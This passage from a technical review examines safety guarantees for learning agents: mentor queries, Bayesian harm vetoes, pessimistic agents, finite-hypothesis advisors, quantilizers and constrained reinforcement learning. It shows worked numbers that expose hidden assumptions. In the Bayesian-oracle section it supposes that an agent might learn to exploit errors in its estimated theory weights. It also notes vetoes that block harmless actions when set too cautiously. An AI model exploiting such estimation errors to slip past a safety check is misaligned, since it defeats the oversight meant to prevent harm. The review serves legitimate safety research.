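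Any algorithm whose share of queries shrinks to zero also has worst-case regret that tends to 1 on problems like this, even if it knows L and all the inputs in advance. Each error adds little regret, but the agent makes too many of them.

The positive theorem applies only if the class contains the mentor's policy. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on 1 per cent of inputs, the agent in the one-dimensional example makes about 10,000 mistakes instead of 100, and the bound on added risk rises from 0.01·L to about L. The user knows neither L nor the mentor's true policy, so they cannot tell how much a slightly wrong class matters.

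Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption of a known class as standard in online learning. They also argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

### When actions change the world

Comparing the agent and mentor on the same inputs ignores that the agent's mistakes can lead it into worse situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead starts both in the same state and compares the rewards they collect on their separate paths. Under this comparison, an agent that enters a trap loses reward in every later round.

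The paper proves that an algorithm with total regret R in the catastrophe model has reward regret at most (T + 1)·R. Roughly, R limits how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's, and that drift can lower each of the T rewards. This is why R has to shrink to zero. The final algorithm has reward regret of order L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms, and the number of queries grows at the same rate. If L = 1 and there are no other constants, getting the average loss below 0.1 per round takes 10,000 rounds for n = 1 but 10²² rounds for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are barely sublinear in high dimensions, and suggest that an initial data set could help.

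The algorithm sets its threshold and query probability from T. The paper says that the doubling trick removes the need to know T in advance, but the trick doesn't seem to keep the total risk tending to zero. For n = 1, a stage of m rounds has a risk bound proportional to m^(−1/4). Over stages of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds, these bounds add up to 6.3 times the constant of proportionality. Three quarters of that comes from the first eight stages, and more caution in later stages can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

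Running past a planned horizon does less damage. For a class with Littlestone dimension d, the paper's results imply that the total added risk is at most L·r·d/p for any run length. An agent that keeps its settings stays within that limit but keeps asking in at least a fraction p of rounds. The theorem also still holds if n is wrong, but the risk shrinks more slowly as T grows if n is too large, and the agent asks far more often if n is too small.

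Local generalisation is the harder assumption to check. Plaut and colleagues defend it as fundamental to intelligence. Their example is a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar cancer risks. They argue that if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the images would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only the distance to its nearest relevant experience, not the whole description. But if that distance is measured badly, a dangerous input could look familiar, and the agent would not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues compare the need for an accurate distance to the need for a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

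### The prior weight of the true theory

In Bayesian proposals, which do not need a distance, the agent starts with a list of theories about the world and gives each a prior weight. After every observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of that observation under the theory, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use these weights to veto dangerous actions. They judge each action by the worst prediction among plausible theories, where a theory is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. Averaging the theories' predictions could hide a danger, because the true theory may belong to a small minority that predicts harm, while using the worst prediction of any theory would block almost every action.

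Suppose four theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and only the last predicts that an action will cause harm. With α = 0.05, the last theory is not plausible and the action goes ahead, but with α = 0.01 it is plausible and the veto applies.

The guarantee requires the true theory to stay plausible. Misleading data can reduce its weight, but one divided by that weight behaves like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or worse, so it does not rise on average. Such a gambler has at most a probability δ of ever multiplying the starting sum by 1/δ. If the true theory starts with weight w, its weight therefore stays above δ·w for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem follows if

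α < δ·w.

With that probability, the true chance of harm does not exceed the worst plausible prediction in any round or for any action. The user chooses δ, but w is the prior weight of a theory that nobody has identified. If α is too large, the theorem no longer applies and the true theory may be excluded. If α is too small, far-fetched theories remain under consideration and block harmless actions.

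Bengio and colleagues tested this with a ten-option bandit that "explodes" when a reward exceeds a limit. The hidden vector behind the rewards had 1,024 equally weighted possibilities, so w was known, and a 1 per cent failure probability would require α below about 0.00001. The veto rarely applied when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent, but it blocked nearly every action when α was close to 0, and the agent earned little. With a large α, the method usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of harm was 50 per cent.

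Two other theorems in the paper avoid α, but each depends on another unknown quantity. One has a bound that divides by δ·w, where w is the unknown weight. With w = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a theory with a weight of one in 10,000 that predicts a 10 per cent chance of harm gives a bound of 1. The other theorem assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution and holds after some unspecified finite number of them. R-UCB's guarantee had the same weakness.

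The paper errs on the side of caution and makes fewer assumptions. It leaves open how to limit excessive caution and how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the weights. An agent might learn to exploit those errors.

### Imitation with a threshold

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had used the same plausibility rule for an agent that copies a human demonstrator. The agent's theories are possible policies of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible policy assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks 20 per cent of the time.

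The true policy stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The agent's behaviour then converges to the demonstrator's, and queries become rarer. For A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over an endless run is at most

A·(24/w + 12)/α³.

Reducing α tenfold raises the limit on querying by a factor of 1,000. For two actions, w = 0.01 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, α has to be 0.0001 and the limit is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

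Another theorem shows that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the agent. With the same figures and 1,000 rounds, its bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than one in 10 to the power of seven million. The theorem establishes a qualitative relationship between the two probabilities, but no safety case could use its bound with these figures.

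In practice the method can do far better than its theoretical limit. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, with about half a million possible policies and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, the agent asked about 487 times on average, and no client quit. If the policies had equal prior weights, the theoretical limit would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

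Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they offer no general guidance on estimating w. Their defence is that the agent can watch the demonstrator first and use the resulting weights as its new prior. If half the remaining weight belongs to policies that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the weight of the true policy. They note that this fails when each rival policy disagrees with the true one only once, each at a different time, because each observation then removes only one rival. They also concede that a computer model of a human will never match the human exactly, so the true policy may not be among the policies the agent considers.

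### Events without a precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) has the same difficulty in a sharper form. Its agent maximises reward while avoiding disasters that its designers cannot describe. The agent collects world-models, starting with the most likely, until they hold a share β of the total weight, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. It asks a mentor when the mentor might do considerably better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

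Suppose E is a catastrophe that has never happened. The class of models includes a doomsday model that matches the true world until E occurs and pays no reward afterwards. As long as this model is among those considered, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

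(1 − β)/(c_E·w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model and c_E is the weight of the doomsday model divided by w.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the factor w matters less than it seems, because a period of mentor-led actions can raise the weight of the true model. This argument does not extend to c_E. The two models predict identical observations until E happens, so safe experience does not change the ratio of their weights. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit of its description, and E takes 100 bits to describe. Then c_E is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even if the agent has learned the true model almost perfectly, a failure probability of 1 per cent requires β to be within about 8 × 10⁻³³ of 1.

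The theorem covers events that nobody can describe, but a user who wants a number must assume a limit on how long the events' descriptions could be. If β is too small for a particular event E, the doomsday model can drop out, and the agent loses the protection it provided. A β closer to 1 makes the agent more cautious. The agent's performance still at least matches the mentor's in the long run, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

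The class must also contain the true world. Cohen and Hutter suggest using a class so large that this assumption is harmless, such as all computable world-models. The agent then cannot be run, and they present it as an ideal that practical methods might approximate.

### A finite list of hypotheses

Kosoy makes the prior weight known by starting with N hypotheses, each with weight 1/N. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the behaviour of an advisor. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to the current weights and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for an episode. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis allows the advisor to take that action. If not, it lets the advisor act. The agent discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold η.

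With N hypotheses, the probability of discarding the true one is at most η·(N − 1), which the user can calculate in advance. For 100 hypotheses, η = 0.0001 keeps it below 1 per cent. A smaller η means more requests for help. The expected number of requests is of order ln N/(η·ε), where ε is the smallest probability with which the advisor takes an optimal action. With the same N and η, and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 460,000.

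Under the theorem, regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), where the discount factor γ sets how much the agent values future rewards. The best settings for η and the episode length depend on γ, so the algorithm is not anytime. They also depend on the loss from recoverable errors, which varies between hypotheses. If this loss parameter is 10 and there are 100 hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the rate is multiplied by about 5,000 and by an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires a planning horizon of about 6 × 10¹⁸ rounds.

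The guarantee still requires that the true environment be on the list and that the advisor never enter a trap, and neither condition can be verified. If the advisor sometimes enters one, the agent can learn to treat the fatal action as safe, because it trusts any action the advisor might take.

Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not such a strong assumption, because people already have it for any task they can perform. The challenge is to transfer it to the algorithm, and with a human advisor, nobody has to write it all down. This is a good argument for using an advisor but a weaker one for assuming a finite list of possible environments. Plaut and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic in many applications, and chose local generalisation partly to avoid it.

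### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* needs neither a mentor nor a list that contains the true world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her paper in *New paper* (2015), using the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market, whether or not this crashes the market. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the choices of ordinary traders. It ranks the actions by estimated usefulness and picks at random from the top share q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

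No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution D. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σ D(a)·c(a)/q = (expected cost under D)/q.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely trading strategies, and one of them causes a crash that costs £10 billion. Picking a strategy from the base distribution has an expected cost of £10 million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten strategies that look most profitable. If the crash strategy is one of them, the expected cost is £1 billion, exactly 100 times the base figure. If the crash strategy looks the most profitable, a maximiser always chooses it, at a cost of £10 billion.

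The factor 1/q is an enforced constant, because the sampling rule guarantees it whatever the costs are. The expected cost under D is also a constant in the bound, and the operator needs to know it to choose q. Suppose the operator accepts a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per decision. If the base rate is one in a million, q = 0.01 meets that target. But 10,000 human decisions without a disaster show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the base rate is below about three in 10,000. The bound for q = 0.01 is then 3 per cent, and even exact imitation (q = 1) isn't certified to meet the target. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million disaster-free decisions.

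There is no cost figure to start from for a kind of disaster that has never happened. If someone guesses a base cost that is 100 times too low, the true bound is 100 times higher than intended. The base distribution can also be wrong. If a model of the traders makes a harmful action ten times as likely as it is among real traders, the limit relative to the real traders rises tenfold. If harm takes several steps, the factors multiply. An agent that quantilizes five separate decisions with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

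### A safe policy known at the start

Constrained reinforcement learning asks an agent to maximise reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. Plaut and colleagues describe two such algorithms (Liu et al., 2021; Stradi et al., 2024) that satisfy constraints the agent doesn't know at first. Both assume periodic resets, observable costs, and that the agent starts with a *strictly* safe policy, whose cost is below the limit by some margin. Plaut and colleagues think the algorithms need such strong assumptions because the agent cannot ask for help.

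The margin between the safe policy's average cost and the limit determines how often the agent can experiment. Suppose the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the average must stay below 0.10, and the safe policy's average is 0.06. An untested policy could cost as much as 1, so the agent can try one in at most 4.3 per cent of episodes and must otherwise follow the safe policy. With no margin, it could not experiment at all. If the safe policy's true average is 0.09, the same schedule allows an overall average of up to 0.129, which is above the limit.

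This margin can be checked by running the policy, unlike a prior weight or an RKHS norm. If 10,000 independent episodes have an average cost of 0.06, the true average is at most about 0.075 with 99 per cent confidence, which leaves a certified margin of 0.025. The check requires a reset after every failure, so it cannot certify a policy against harm that would end the run.
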